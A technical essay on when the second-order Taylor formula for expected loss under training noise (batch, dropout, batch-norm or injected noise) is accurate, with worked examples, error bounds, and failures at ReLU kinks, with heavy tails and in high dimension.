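# Taylor expansions of expected loss under training noise, and when the second-order approximation can be trusted

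## Random perturbations and the second-order formula

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, a large set of numbers, until its outputs on a body of examples come close to the desired ones. Randomness enters this process at several points. A common way to study its effect is to approximate the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, with a quadratic around a noise-free point and then average over the noise. Under this approximation, noise changes the average loss by half the curvature times the variance. The formula takes a few lines to derive and was known decades before it was applied to neural networks. It is exact for some losses but misses the effect of noise entirely for others.

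### Basic terms

The vector θ contains the model's parameters. The loss L(θ) is the average over the data of Lₓ(θ), the loss on example x. The gradient G is the vector of first derivatives of L and points in the direction in which L rises fastest. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L and describes its curvature. Large positive eigenvalues correspond to directions in which L curves sharply upward, and eigenvalues near zero to directions in which it barely curves.

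Gradient descent repeats the update θ → θ − ηG, where the learning rate η scales the step. Calculating G from all the data at every step takes too much computation, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which replaces G with the average gradient over a random batch of B examples, where B is the batch size.

A perturbation ξ is a random displacement from a fixed point, with mean zero unless stated otherwise. Its covariance matrix C has the variance of each entry of ξ on the diagonal and the covariances between entries elsewhere. The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries.

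### Where the noise comes from

To apply the formula to a particular kind of noise, one has to settle what moves and what it moves around.

A random batch gives a gradient g that differs from the noiseless gradient G. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, write Σ for the covariance of the gradient across single examples, so the gradient averaged over a batch of B examples has covariance Σ/B. A noiseless step would land at the deterministic point θ − ηG, but the actual step lands at θ − ηg. The perturbation is therefore −η(g − G), with covariance η²Σ/B.

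Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each activation, the output of one of the network's internal units, using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch. *Batch Normalization* (2015), which introduced the technique, states the aim as normalising relative to the statistics of the entire training data. The batch statistics only estimate these, so they add noise to the activations. The deterministic point is the same network with the population mean and standard deviation in place of the batch values. *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization* (2018) splits the average loss into a part with population statistics and a correction for the noise.

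Dropout switches off random units during training by multiplying each unit by a random gate. The deterministic point depends on how the gates are scaled. Let p be the probability of dropping a unit and q = 1 − p. In the usual version, the gate is 0 with probability p and 1/q otherwise, so its mean is 1 and the noise is centred on the full network used after training. *Loop Dropout* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts gates of this kind on an adapter, a small trainable addition to a frozen language model, and gives the variance of each gate as p/q. Without the division by q, the gate has mean q and variance pq, and the noise is centred on a network with a weaker adapter than the one used after training. The survey *Deep Neural Networks Inspired by Differential Equations* (2025) covers related methods that randomise neurons, weights, activations or whole paths through a network.

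Finally, one can add random numbers. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and Ju, 2023) adds them to the weights. *PRISM* (2026) analyses noise on a language model's embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside it, and *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats noise on the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The deterministic point is the network without the noise.

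The experimenter chooses the size of added noise, but the size of batch noise depends on the data and on how well the model fits. According to Marusic, Wenger and colleagues (2026) in *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors*, batch noise in linear regression scales with the residuals. It therefore vanishes at the optimum if the model fits every example perfectly, while noise from sampling the weights remains.

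### Deriving the formula

Start with a single parameter and a perturbation ξ of mean zero and variance σ². Taylor's theorem gives

L(θ + ξ) = L(θ) + L′(θ)ξ + ½L″(θ)ξ² + higher-order terms.

Now average over ξ. L(θ) is a constant and stays as it is. The linear term averages to L′(θ) times the mean of ξ, which is zero. The mean of ξ² is σ². Dropping the higher-order terms leaves

E[L(θ + ξ)] ≈ L(θ) + ½L″(θ)σ².

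For example, if L = θ², θ = 1, and the perturbation ξ is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, the two possible losses are 1.21 and 0.81. The slope adds 0.2 to the first loss and subtracts 0.2 from the second, so its effect cancels in the average. The curvature adds 0.01 to both, so the average loss is 1.01.

With many parameters the expansion is

L(θ + ξ) = L(θ) + Gᵀξ + ½ξᵀHξ + higher-order terms.

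The linear term again averages to zero. The quadratic term is a sum over pairs of parameters, ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼξᵢξⱼ, and the average of ξᵢξⱼ is by definition Cᵢⱼ. Since both matrices are symmetric, the sum of HᵢⱼCᵢⱼ is the trace of their product, which gives the second-order formula:

E[L(θ + ξ)] ≈ L(θ) + ½ tr(HC).

The remainder is the exact average minus the second-order approximation. If the Hessian does not change too fast, the size of the remainder is at most a constant times the average of |ξ|³, as in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026).

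The covariance C determines how tr(HC) weights the curvatures of the loss. Independent noise of equal variance in every direction has C = σ²I, and the formula becomes L(θ) + (σ²/2) tr(H), where the second term penalises the sum of all curvatures. *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* derives this form for logits, with σ²/2 as the regularisation strength. Christopher Bishop's 1995 result on noisy inputs starts from the same expansion. For the gradient noise of SGD, *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) lists other common assumptions, including that C is proportional to H. In that case tr(HC) is proportional to tr(H²), the sum of the squared curvatures, so a few sharply curved directions can dominate it.

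The linear term vanishes only on average. In any single draw it is of order σ, while the curvature term is of order σ², so the linear term dominates when the noise is small and the gradient is not close to zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore evaluate the loss at both θ + ξ and θ − ξ and average the two, which cancels the linear term. They also tested the second-order formula on fine-tuned networks by comparing the mean change in loss over 100 Gaussian draws with the value from the Hessian trace, and found an approximation error of less than 3%. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence that the formula holds for much larger noise.

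### Older uses in statistics and engineering

The same expansion applies to any smooth function L of a random quantity, not only a neural network's loss. Scientists who compute one quantity from measurements of another have long needed the mean and variance of the result. Engineers call the technique propagation of error, and statisticians use a close relative, the delta method. Harry Ku's 1965 *Notes on the Use of Propagation of Error Formulas*, from the National Bureau of Standards, gives the example of an engineer who designs a circuit around a resistor of a certain value and then receives a lot in which every resistor is slightly different. Ku expands the function to second order, averages, and finds that its mean differs from its value at the mean input by half the second derivative times the variance, with covariance terms if there are several variables.

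Ver Hoef (2012), in *Who Invented the Delta Method?*, traced the delta method to an overlooked article in an obscure journal, but *A History of the Delta Method and Some New Results* (2023) concludes that nobody seems to know for certain when the first paper appeared. Metrologists often stop at first order. According to Wang and Iyer (2005), in *On Higher Order Corrections for Propagating Uncertainties*, the international guide to measurement uncertainty recommends a first-order expansion and suggests second order where that is not adequate. A committee draft amendment to the guide, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), would add the second-order term, half the curvature times the variance, to the estimate itself when the function is markedly nonlinear.

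### Quadratic losses, and noise with a nonzero mean

If L is a quadratic function of the quantity the noise perturbs, the Taylor expansion stops at the second-order term, so the formula is exact. The noise can be large, skewed or discrete, as long as its variance is finite, because the expected loss depends on the noise only through its mean and covariance.

Linear regression with squared loss is the standard instance. Suppose the weights are random with mean θ and covariance C, the rows of X hold the inputs and y holds the targets. Then

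E‖Xw − y‖² = ‖Xθ − y‖² + tr(XᵀXC),

with an equals sign. Marusic and colleagues state this for Gaussian weights, and since the Hessian is 2XᵀX, the last term is just ½ tr(HC). *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty* (2023) proves the corresponding fact for perturbations of the data matrix X: the squared loss equals its second-order expansion. Exactness does not carry over to neural networks merely because they use a squared loss. The output of a network with several layers is not linear in its weights, so squaring the output error produces powers higher than two.

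If the noise has a mean m that is not zero, the linear term survives and the quadratic term picks up an extra piece:

E[L(θ + ξ)] ≈ L(θ) + Gᵀm + ½mᵀHm + ½ tr(HC).

Alternatively, one can expand around θ + m, where the remaining noise has mean zero, and use the original formula with the loss and Hessian at that point. The two approaches agree exactly for a quadratic loss but differ in the higher-order terms for other losses, so it matters which point an author has chosen.

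The SGD update is the natural example. Relative to θ, the displacement −ηg has mean −ηG and covariance η²Σ/B. Substituting these gives the expression of McCandlish and colleagues for the expected loss after one step,

L(θ) − η|G|² + ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

The term −η|G|² is the step's average progress, and it appears only because the displacement has a nonzero mean. Batch noise enters the formula only through tr(HΣ)/B.

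### A worked example

The simplest loss for which the formula fails is L = θ⁴. It arises as the squared error of a network that multiplies its input by θ twice, when the input is 1 and the target output is 0.

Let ξ be Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². Multiplying out,

(θ + ξ)⁴ = θ⁴ + 4θ³ξ + 6θ²ξ² + 4θξ³ + ξ⁴.

The odd powers of ξ average to zero, because the Gaussian distribution is symmetric. The mean of ξ² is σ² and the mean of ξ⁴ is 3σ⁴. The exact expected loss is therefore

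θ⁴ + 6θ²σ² + 3σ⁴.

The second derivative of θ⁴ is 12θ², so the second-order formula gives θ⁴ + 6θ²σ² and omits 3σ⁴.

| θ | σ | Exact expected loss | Second-order formula | Share of the noise effect that the formula omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0603 | 1.06 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 33% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 100% |

The term that the second-order formula omits is σ²/(2θ²) times the term it keeps. At θ = 1, this ratio is 0.5% for σ = 0.1, where the formula is excellent, and 50% for σ = 1, where it is poor. Whether noise is small enough for the formula therefore depends on θ. The curvature, 12θ², changes substantially over a distance comparable to θ, so a perturbation of that size reaches points where the curvature is very different from its value at the starting point.

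At θ = 0 the Hessian is zero, so the formula predicts that noise has no effect on the expected loss for any σ, even though every displacement raises the loss. Shrinking σ makes the absolute error tiny, but the formula still misses the entire effect. The small absolute error therefore doesn't help an analyst who wants the change in loss due to noise rather than the loss itself.

The exact expected loss also depends on the shape of the noise, but the formula includes only its variance. If ξ is +σ or −σ with equal probability instead of Gaussian, the variance is the same but the mean of ξ⁴ falls to σ⁴. At θ = 1 and σ = 1, the exact answer then drops from 10 to 8 (the average of 0⁴ and 2⁴), while the formula still gives 7. Dropout with p = ½ produces this kind of two-valued noise, with gates of 0 or 2 around a mean of 1. Zhu and colleagues accordingly treat the expansion of their dropout objective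 only as a local description. With four gates, they can write the exact objective as an average over 16 on-off patterns.

### Why batch size matters

Averaging over a batch of B independent examples divides the variance of the perturbation by B. Suppose the examples deviate from their common mean by ε₁, …, ε_B, each with variance s². Their average deviates by (ε₁ + … + ε_B)/B. Squaring the sum gives B squared terms, each with mean s², and B(B − 1) cross terms εᵢεⱼ, which average to zero because the examples are independent. Dividing by B² gives a variance of Bs²/B² = s²/B. The same argument, applied to each pair of gradient entries, turns Σ into Σ/B.

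This argument depends on the examples being independent. If every pair of examples has correlation ρ, the National Bureau of Standards notes give the variance as (s²/B)(1 + (B − 1)ρ), which approaches ρs² as the batch grows. With ρ = 0.1, averaging 100 examples reduces the variance to about 11% of s², compared with 1% for independent examples. Drawing without replacement from a finite dataset lowers the variance below its value for independent examples. McCandlish and colleagues note that, for a dataset of D examples, the variance scales like 1/B − 1/D, so it reaches zero when the batch is the whole dataset.

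In the θ⁴ example with θ = 1 and s = 1, we can replace σ² with s²/B to see how batch size affects the approximation. A batch of one gives the inaccurate row of the table, where the exact expected loss is 10 and the second-order formula gives 7. For a batch of four, the exact value is 2.69 and the formula gives 2.5. For a batch of 100, they are 1.0603 and 1.06. The formula keeps the noise term 6/B and omits 3/B². It therefore becomes less accurate as the noise becomes more important, because halving the batch doubles the kept term but quadruples the omitted one.

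## What the formula leaves out, and when that is small

For the loss θ⁴ under Gaussian noise, the second-order formula omits only one term, 3σ⁴. Most losses have infinitely many such terms. Whether the omitted terms matter depends on the loss, the shape of the noise, and how many parameters the noise perturbs at once.

### The next terms

With one parameter, carrying the expansion two steps further and then averaging gives

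E[L(θ + ξ)] = L + ½L″σ² + (1/6)L‴μ₃ + (1/24)L⁽⁴⁾μ₄ + …

All derivatives are evaluated at θ. The third central moment, μ₃, is the mean of ξ³, which is zero for symmetric noise and large for lopsided noise. The fourth, μ₄, is the mean of ξ⁴, and rare large displacements dominate it.

Both moments shrink when ξ is an average over a batch. Let ξ again be the mean of B independent deviations ε₁, …, ε_B, each with variance s². In the cube of the sum, any product in which some εᵢ appears only once averages to zero, so only the B pure cubes survive. Dividing by B³ gives μ₃ = κ₃/B², where κ₃ is the mean of ε³ for a single example. The fourth power leaves B pure fourth powers and 3B(B − 1) products of the form εᵢ²εⱼ², each with mean s⁴. Dividing by B⁴ gives

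μ₄ = 3s⁴/B² + κ₄/B³,

where κ₄ is the mean of ε⁴ minus 3s⁴.

Statisticians call κ₃ and κ₄ cumulants. When independent quantities are added, their cumulants add too, so the nth cumulant of a batch average is κₙ/Bⁿ⁻¹. For a Gaussian, every cumulant after the variance is zero. Averaging makes noise more Gaussian as well as smaller, because the higher cumulants shrink faster than the variance as B grows.

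Collecting powers of B gives

E[L(θ + ξ)] = L + s²L″/(2B) + (κ₃L‴/6 + s⁴L⁽⁴⁾/8)/B² + terms of order 1/B³.

The second-order term falls as 1/B and the leading error as 1/B². Part of that error comes from skewness, and the rest remains even when the noise is Gaussian. Nothing else contributes at order 1/B², because the fifth and sixth moments both fall as 1/B³. Adding only the third-derivative term corrects just the skewness part, so the error generally still falls as 1/B².

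For L = θ⁴ at θ = 1 with s = 1, the expansion ends at the fourth-order term, so the expected loss is exactly 1 + 6/B + (3 + 4κ₃)/B² + κ₄/B³. The table compares noise of +1 or −1, Gaussian noise, and exponential noise, which is a random waiting time minus its mean and has κ₃ = 2 and κ₄ = 6.

| B | Second-order formula | Exact, two-valued noise | Exact, Gaussian noise | Exact, exponential noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
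| 1 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 24 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.656 | 2.688 | 3.281 |
| 16 | 1.375 | 1.3862 | 1.3867 | 1.4194 |
| 100 | 1.06 | 1.0603 | 1.0603 | 1.0611 |

By B = 16 the two symmetric kinds of noise give almost the same answer, because they differ only in κ₄ and its effect falls as 1/B³. The error for exponential noise is still almost four times as large. At moderate batch sizes, skewness is therefore the first feature of the noise to check before using the formula.

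The same orders appear with other large quantities in place of B. In *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), that quantity is the network width m. The expected loss is the loss of a limiting network plus a variance term of order 1/m, with an error of order 1/m².

Measurement is needed to determine which omitted term dominates in a real network. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, measured the remainder of the quadratic expansion along the training updates of small convolutional networks with a smooth activation function. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the average remainder was close to cubic in the size of the step, but on CIFAR-100 a fourth-power term made up about 40% of it.

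For Gaussian noise, the whole series has a compact form. Suppose that every parameter receives independent noise of variance σ², and write Δ for the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives over all parameters, so that ΔL = tr(H). Then

E[L(θ + ξ)] = L + (σ²/2)ΔL + (σ²/2)²Δ²L/2! + (σ²/2)³Δ³L/3! + …

This is the series for an exponential, usually written exp(½σ²Δ)L, and the second-order formula consists of its first two terms. The same operator solves the heat equation, so averaging a loss over Gaussian noise blurs it just as diffusion blurs a temperature profile. For a general covariance C, the sum of Cᵢⱼ∂ᵢ∂ⱼ over all pairs of parameters replaces σ²Δ. Writing the series as an exponential does not guarantee that it converges.

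### Bounds on the remainder

Taylor's theorem gives a bound that avoids the infinite series. If |L‴| is at most M₃ at every point the noise can reach, the remainder is at most M₃E|ξ|³/6. For a batch average, E|ξ|³ falls only as B^(−3/2), more slowly than the 1/B² derived above. The bound is looser because taking absolute values removes the cancellation between positive and negative displacements.

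A bound on the fourth derivative restores the faster rate. If |L⁽⁴⁾| is at most M₄, the remainder differs from the skewness term L‴μ₃/6 by at most M₄μ₄/24. For Gaussian noise the skewness term is zero, so the remainder is at most M₄σ⁴/8. With L = θ⁴ the fourth derivative is 24 everywhere, and the bound equals the true remainder, 3σ⁴.

For some losses, the error shrinks only as σ³. One example is |θ|³, whose second derivative, 6|θ|, has a corner at zero. At θ = 0, the formula gives no effect, while the exact average under Gaussian noise is about 1.6σ³.

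Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, proved bounds for Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each of n parameters. Despite the title, the bounds do not require the function to be convex.

| Assumption about the loss | What the bound limits | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| The loss changes by at most M₁ per unit of distance | Effect of noise on the expected loss | σM₁√n |
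| The gradient changes by at most M₂ per unit of distance | Effect of noise on the expected loss | ½σ²M₂n |
| The Hessian changes by at most M₃ per unit of distance | Remainder of the second-order formula | σ³M₃(n + 3)^(3/2)/6 |

The last constant is 1/3 in the theorem, but Nesterov's proof gives the sharper 1/6. Only the last bound concerns the formula's accuracy. The other two limit the whole effect of the noise, and the middle one is exact for a quadratic loss with curvature M₂ in every direction.

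A bound on the remainder is useful only if it is small compared with the term the formula keeps. That term can be zero even where the loss is strongly curved. At the origin of x² − y² + y⁴, the curvatures are +2 and −2, so tr(HC) is zero when the noise has the same variance σ² in both directions. If the noise is Gaussian, the entire change in expected loss is 3σ⁴, which comes from the remainder.

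Gaussian noise can reach any point, so a condition on "every point that the noise can reach" must hold everywhere. For example, let L = exp(θ²) at θ = 0. The loss there is 1 and its second derivative is 2, so the formula gives 1 + σ², while the exact average is 1/√(1 − 2σ²). At σ = 0.5, the formula gives 1.25 and the exact average is 1.41. Once σ reaches 1/√2, about 0.71, the exact average is infinite, but the formula gives 1.5. The average diverges even though every derivative at zero and every moment of the noise is finite, because the loss grows at least as fast as the Gaussian tail shrinks.

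Introductions to the delta method usually state a weaker condition. Feiveson, in *Explanation of the delta method*, says the first-order approximation of a variance is good only if the variable has a high probability of being close to its mean. High probability is not enough for an expected loss, because a displacement that occurs once in a thousand draws and raises the loss by 1,000 still adds 1 to the average.

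One can deal with this by splitting the average at some distance r from θ. Within r, a local bound on the third derivative limits the error. Beyond r, the error is at most a bound on the loss times the probability of landing there, plus a similar term for the quadratic. With one parameter and r = 5σ, a Gaussian perturbation lands outside about six times in ten million. If the loss never exceeds 100, that region adds less than 0.0001 to the expected loss.

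The moments in the bounds also have to exist. *Moment Approximations*, a course handout from the University of Western Ontario, assumes that the random variable has enough finite moments. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a finite variance, but its E|ξ|³ and μ₄ are infinite. Under such noise the expected value of θ⁴ is infinite, but the second-order formula still gives a finite number. A larger batch does not help, because the average of any finite number of such variables still has an infinite fourth moment. In neural networks, this is a concern with heavy-tailed gradient noise and with batch normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation that can be close to zero.

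### When two terms are too few

The formula can be inaccurate even for a smooth function with bounded derivatives of every order if the noise is large enough. The cosine is a useful example because its average under Gaussian noise can be written exactly. At x = 0 its value is 1 and its second derivative is −1, so the formula gives 1 − σ²/2, while the exact average is exp(−σ²/2).

| σ | Exact average of cos | Second-order formula | With the fourth-order term added |
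|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.875 | 0.883 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.135 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.011 | −3.5 | 6.6 |

The average could be −1 only if every draw landed exactly at the bottom of a trough. At σ = 2, the noise spreads over hills and troughs alike, so the average is close to zero. The approximation fails here because it replaces the cosine with a parabola that matches it at x = 0 but keeps falling as x moves away from 0.

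In this case the series converges for every σ, because the factorials in its denominators eventually outgrow the powers of σ. At σ = 2 the successive truncations are −1, 1, −0.33, 0.33, 0.07, 0.16, 0.130 and 0.137. Only the last is within 1% of the exact value, and it requires the sixteenth derivative, which nobody calculates for a neural network's loss. Adding one term to the second-order approximation, the most anyone is likely to try, moves the estimate from −1 to 1.

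A faster wave, cos(ωx), averages to exp(−ω²σ²/2), so the formula's accuracy depends on the product ωσ. The formula is good when the noise is much smaller than the distance over which the function turns, and useless when it is larger. If a loss is a sum of waves of different lengths, averaging over the noise barely changes the long ones and nearly removes the short ones. The formula is accurate only for the waves that are long compared with σ.

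### When the series diverges

Some functions contain waves of every length. One is 1/(1 + x²), a smooth bump of height 1, which equals the integral of exp(−ω)cos(ωx) over all positive ω. However small σ is, some of those waves are too short for it. Averaging the Taylor series of the bump at x = 0 term by term gives

1 − σ² + 3σ⁴ − 15σ⁶ + 105σ⁸ − …

The coefficients are products of odd numbers: 1, 1 × 3, 1 × 3 × 5 and so on. Each term is the size of the previous one multiplied by σ² and the next odd number. Since the odd numbers grow without limit, the terms eventually grow too, and the series diverges for every σ above zero.

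At σ = 0.5 the exact average is 0.843. The second-order formula gives 0.75, which is 0.093 too low. Adding further terms gives 0.94, then 0.70, then 1.11. None of these is more accurate than the second-order formula, and even the first is 0.095 too high.

The same series is very accurate when the noise is smaller. At σ = 0.1 the exact average is 0.990286, the formula gives 0.99, and one more term gives 0.9903. The terms shrink for about fifty steps and then grow. Such a series is called asymptotic. With a fixed number of terms, the error becomes negligible relative to the last kept term as σ goes to zero, but the sum diverges if one keeps adding terms at a fixed σ. For this bump the exact average always lies between two successive truncations, so the error is no larger than the first omitted term.

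The divergence comes from the tails of the noise. The Taylor series of 1/(1 + x²) converges only when |x| is below 1, and Gaussian noise always has some probability of falling outside that range. If the noise is instead +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, every draw is within the range, and the series 1 − 0.25 + 0.0625 − … converges to the correct expected value, 0.8.

The Gaussian series also diverges for the logistic loss log(1 + eˣ), which many classifiers minimise, because its Taylor series at x = 0 converges only for |x| below π. At x = 0, where the classifier is undecided, the loss is 0.693 and the curvature is ¼. With noise of standard deviation 1 on x, the exact average is 0.806 and the formula gives 0.818, which overstates the effect of the noise by about 11%. With standard deviation 3, the exact average is 1.39 and the formula gives 1.82, which overstates the effect by about 60%.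 The error grows because the formula assumes the curvature stays at ¼, but the actual loss approaches a straight line on either side of x = 0.

Divergence is therefore no reason to avoid the second-order formula at small σ. But seeing the next one or two terms shrink doesn't show that the sum has settled. For the bump at σ = 0.5, the first two corrections shrink from 0.25 to 0.19, even though the series diverges.

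### When the loss has a kink

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function that outputs max(0, x). Its slope is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, with a corner at zero. On either side of the corner its second derivative is zero, so the second-order formula predicts that noise has no effect. But at x = 0, half of the noise draws are positive, and Gaussian noise raises the average output from 0 to σ/√(2π), or about 0.399σ.

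No choice of second derivative could fix this, because the formula gives a multiple of σ² and the true effect is proportional to σ, which is far larger when σ is small. Rounding off the corner doesn't help much either if the rounding is narrower than the noise. Softplus, τ log(1 + exp(x/τ)), is a smooth version of ReLU in which τ sets the width of the bend, and its second derivative at zero is 1/(4τ). With τ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the formula predicts that noise raises the average by 0.125, but the actual rise is about 0.034.

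The effect disappears quickly away from the corner. The noise raises the average output by 0.083σ at one standard deviation from the corner, 0.0085σ at two and 0.0004σ at three. In *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2023) use this to extend the second-order formula to ReLU networks. They fix a point inside a region where the network is smooth and let σ go to zero. The probability that the noise moves the point out of the region falls exponentially fast, so the formula holds in the limit. The argument is sound, but it requires the noise to be small compared with the distance to the nearest kink. In a large network, each pair of a unit and a training example adds a kink, and some kinks are bound to be very close.

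Another approach is to average first and then differentiate. According to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, averaging a function over Gaussian noise makes it infinitely differentiable, even if the original function has kinks. For ReLU, the averaged output as a function of x has a second derivative of 0.399/σ at x = 0. This curvature exists only in the averaged function, and its size depends on the noise. The second derivative of an average equals the average of the second derivative for smooth functions, but the two can differ for functions with kinks.

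### How averaging over data restores a σ² term

A network's loss is an average over many examples, and few of them sit exactly at a kink. Suppose that the input z to a ReLU varies across the data with probability density p(z), and that noise independent of z shifts it by ξ. For positive ξ, the units that switch on are those with z between −ξ and 0. They make up a share of about p(0)ξ of the data. For each of them, a prediction from the slope at z is too low by some amount between 0 and ξ, on average ξ/2. The product is ½ξ²p(0). Negative shifts give the same answer, because units that switch off stop at zero instead of following the line downward. Averaging over ξ leaves

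½σ²p(0),

half the variance of the noise times the density of inputs at the kink. Itin proves a general version of this, in which the next term is −ξ³p′(0)/6.

When z is a standard Gaussian, the approximation ½σ²p(0) can be checked against an exact result. Then z + ξ is Gaussian with variance 1 + σ², and its average ReLU output is 0.399√(1 + σ²). At σ = 0.5, the noise raises the average by 0.047, and the approximation gives 0.050. Averaging the second derivatives of the individual examples instead gives zero.

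The population loss, the average over the whole data distribution, can have an ordinary Hessian and obey the second-order formula while the Hessian that software computes leaves out part of the curvature. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) call this "missing curvature" in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*. The second derivative of ReLU is a Dirac delta, a spike of zero width that integrates to 1, but standard software sets it to zero everywhere, including at the corner.

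Dauphin and colleagues found that the omission has practical effects. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on the size of the gradient, which makes the update depend explicitly on the Hessian. Without the penalty, ReLU and its smooth relative GELU both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Strengthening the penalty over a moderate range raised accuracy with GELU and lowered it with ReLU. They then replaced ReLU's zero second derivative with a Gaussian bump, leaving its output and slope unchanged, and the modified ReLU nearly matched GELU. When they set GELU's second derivative to zero, it did about as badly as ReLU.

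Restoring the spike exactly would not solve the problem. In a family of activations that runs from GELU towards ReLU, accuracy with the gradient penalty fell as the region of high curvature became narrower and taller. Dauphin and colleagues attribute this to very noisy curvature estimates from single batches, since a narrow spike gives mostly zeros and occasionally a huge value. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that takes a short step uphill before measuring the gradient, works with both ReLU and GELU. Its finite step crosses kinks and captures their effect without any second derivative.

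Itin measured the missing part, the curvature from kinks, in a small ReLU network trained to imitate a fixed one on Gaussian inputs, where this curvature has an exact formula. Along the training steps, it was −2.13% of the curvature from the ordinary Hessian, in agreement with that exact formula. In batch-normalised residual networks it was also negative, and three to six times as large relative to the ordinary curvature.

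Noise at a kink always raises the unit's average output, but this lowers the loss if the output was too low, which explains the negative sign. A kink's contribution to the loss is ½σ²p(0) times the average slope of the loss with respect to the unit's output, taken over the examples at the kink. It can have either sign, and it is zero if the network fits those examples perfectly. In Itin's networks with several units, the curvature from kinks was negative in some directions and positive in others.

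With a finite dataset, whether the software's Hessian is correct depends on how σ compares with the spacing between inputs near the kink. If 1,000 inputs have a density of 0.4 there, neighbouring inputs are about 0.0025 apart. Noise much smaller than this rarely pushes any input across the kink, so the software's Hessian is correct. Noise much larger than this, but still small compared with the overall spread of the inputs, pushes many across, and the extra term ½σ²p(0) appears. With a batch of 128 inputs, the spacing is about 0.02, so the extra term appears only at larger noise. An experiment that tests the formula only at extremely small σ can therefore confirm a Hessian that is wrong for the noise that training produces.

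Replacing ReLU with Softplus removes the discrepancy, however small τ is, because the second derivatives then exist for every example and their average over the data is correct to order σ². The formula can still be poor at a single input, as it was for Softplus at x = 0 above. It overestimates the effect for the few inputs inside the bend and underestimates it for the many just outside, but these errors cancel to second order over a smooth distribution of inputs.

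### Why small noise on each parameter is not enough

All the examples so far concern one variable. Suppose now that the loss depends on n parameters through

L(θ) = 1 − exp(−‖θ‖²/2),

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector. The loss is zero at the origin and rises to at most 1 far away. The Hessian at the origin is the identity matrix, so for independent noise of variance σ² on each parameter the formula gives nσ²/2. The exact answer for Gaussian noise is 1 − (1 + σ²) to the power −n/2.

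A loss that treats the parameters separately, the sum of 1 − exp(−θᵢ²/2) over all i, has the same value and Hessian at the origin. The table compares the two losses for a million parameters.

| σ | Typical length of the perturbation | Second-order formula | Exact, joint loss | Exact, separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00499 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.500 |
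| 0.003 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.989 | 4.500 |

At σ = 0.003, the formula gives 4.5 for a joint loss that cannot exceed 1, even though no parameter has moved by more than about 0.02. The formula is accurate to better than one part in 100,000 for the separate losses under the same noise.

The length of the perturbation explains this. Its square is a sum of n squares, each with mean σ², so the length is close to σ√n. With a million parameters and σ = 0.001, the length is 1, give or take less than 0.001. Almost every draw therefore lands at about distance 1 from the point where the analyst measured the Hessian. At that distance, the joint loss differs noticeably from its quadratic approximation. The separate losses depend on only one coordinate at a time, and each coordinate is still extremely close to zero.

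The next term in the series for the joint loss is −n(n + 2)σ⁴/8. It sums small contributions from about n² pairs of parameters whose squares interact, so it becomes comparable to the second-order term once nσ² is near 1. The separate losses have only n such contributions. The Hessian at a single point is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

The error bound for the Hessian-based formula also depends on σ√n, since its factor σ³(n + 3)^(3/2) is nearly (σ√n)³. For the joint loss, M₃ is about 1.38, so the bound at σ = 0.001 is 0.23. The actual error is 0.107.

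This changes what counts as a large batch. Suppose each parameter of the joint loss has a per-example standard deviation of 0.1 and the batch average is Gaussian. The formula then gives 5,000/B. For a batch of 100 that is 50, while the true value is practically 1. For a batch of 10,000 the formula gives 0.5 and the true value is 0.393. The error falls to a few per cent only at 100,000, where the formula gives 0.05 and the true value is 0.0488. The formula is accurate only when ns²/B is small, even though the expansion is nominally in powers of 1/B.

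Real networks can behave in the same way. Orvieto and colleagues derived the exact expected loss for a network with two layers of weights, no activation function and a squared loss, when Gaussian noise perturbs all the weights. Besides the second-order terms, it contains a term proportional to σ⁴ times the number of hidden units, which the second-order approximation omits. With the usual scaling of the weights, the second-order terms stay about the same size as the network becomes wider, but the σ⁴ term grows without limit. For one output and many inputs, the ratio of the omitted term to the second-order terms is roughly σ² times the width, so at σ = 0.01 they are about equal when the hidden layer has 10,000 units.

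The extra term comes from noise in one layer multiplying noise in the other. Orvieto and colleagues remove it by perturbing one randomly chosen layer at a time, with twice the variance. Because the loss is quadratic in each layer on its own, this makes the second-order formula exact. In their experiment with 50 hidden units, both ways of adding noise led training to minimise the loss the formula predicts, but with 300 units only the layer-by-layer noise did.

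High dimension alone does not make the expansion fail, as the example of separate losses shows. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) gives a less artificial case, a simple network in which products of individual weights act as the coefficients of a linear model. With the scaling used in that analysis, the terms of third order and above add up to at most a constant divided by √d over a number of steps proportional to d, where d is the number of parameters. The expansion therefore gets better as d grows, even though those terms look large in high dimension because they contain a cube of the gradient vector.

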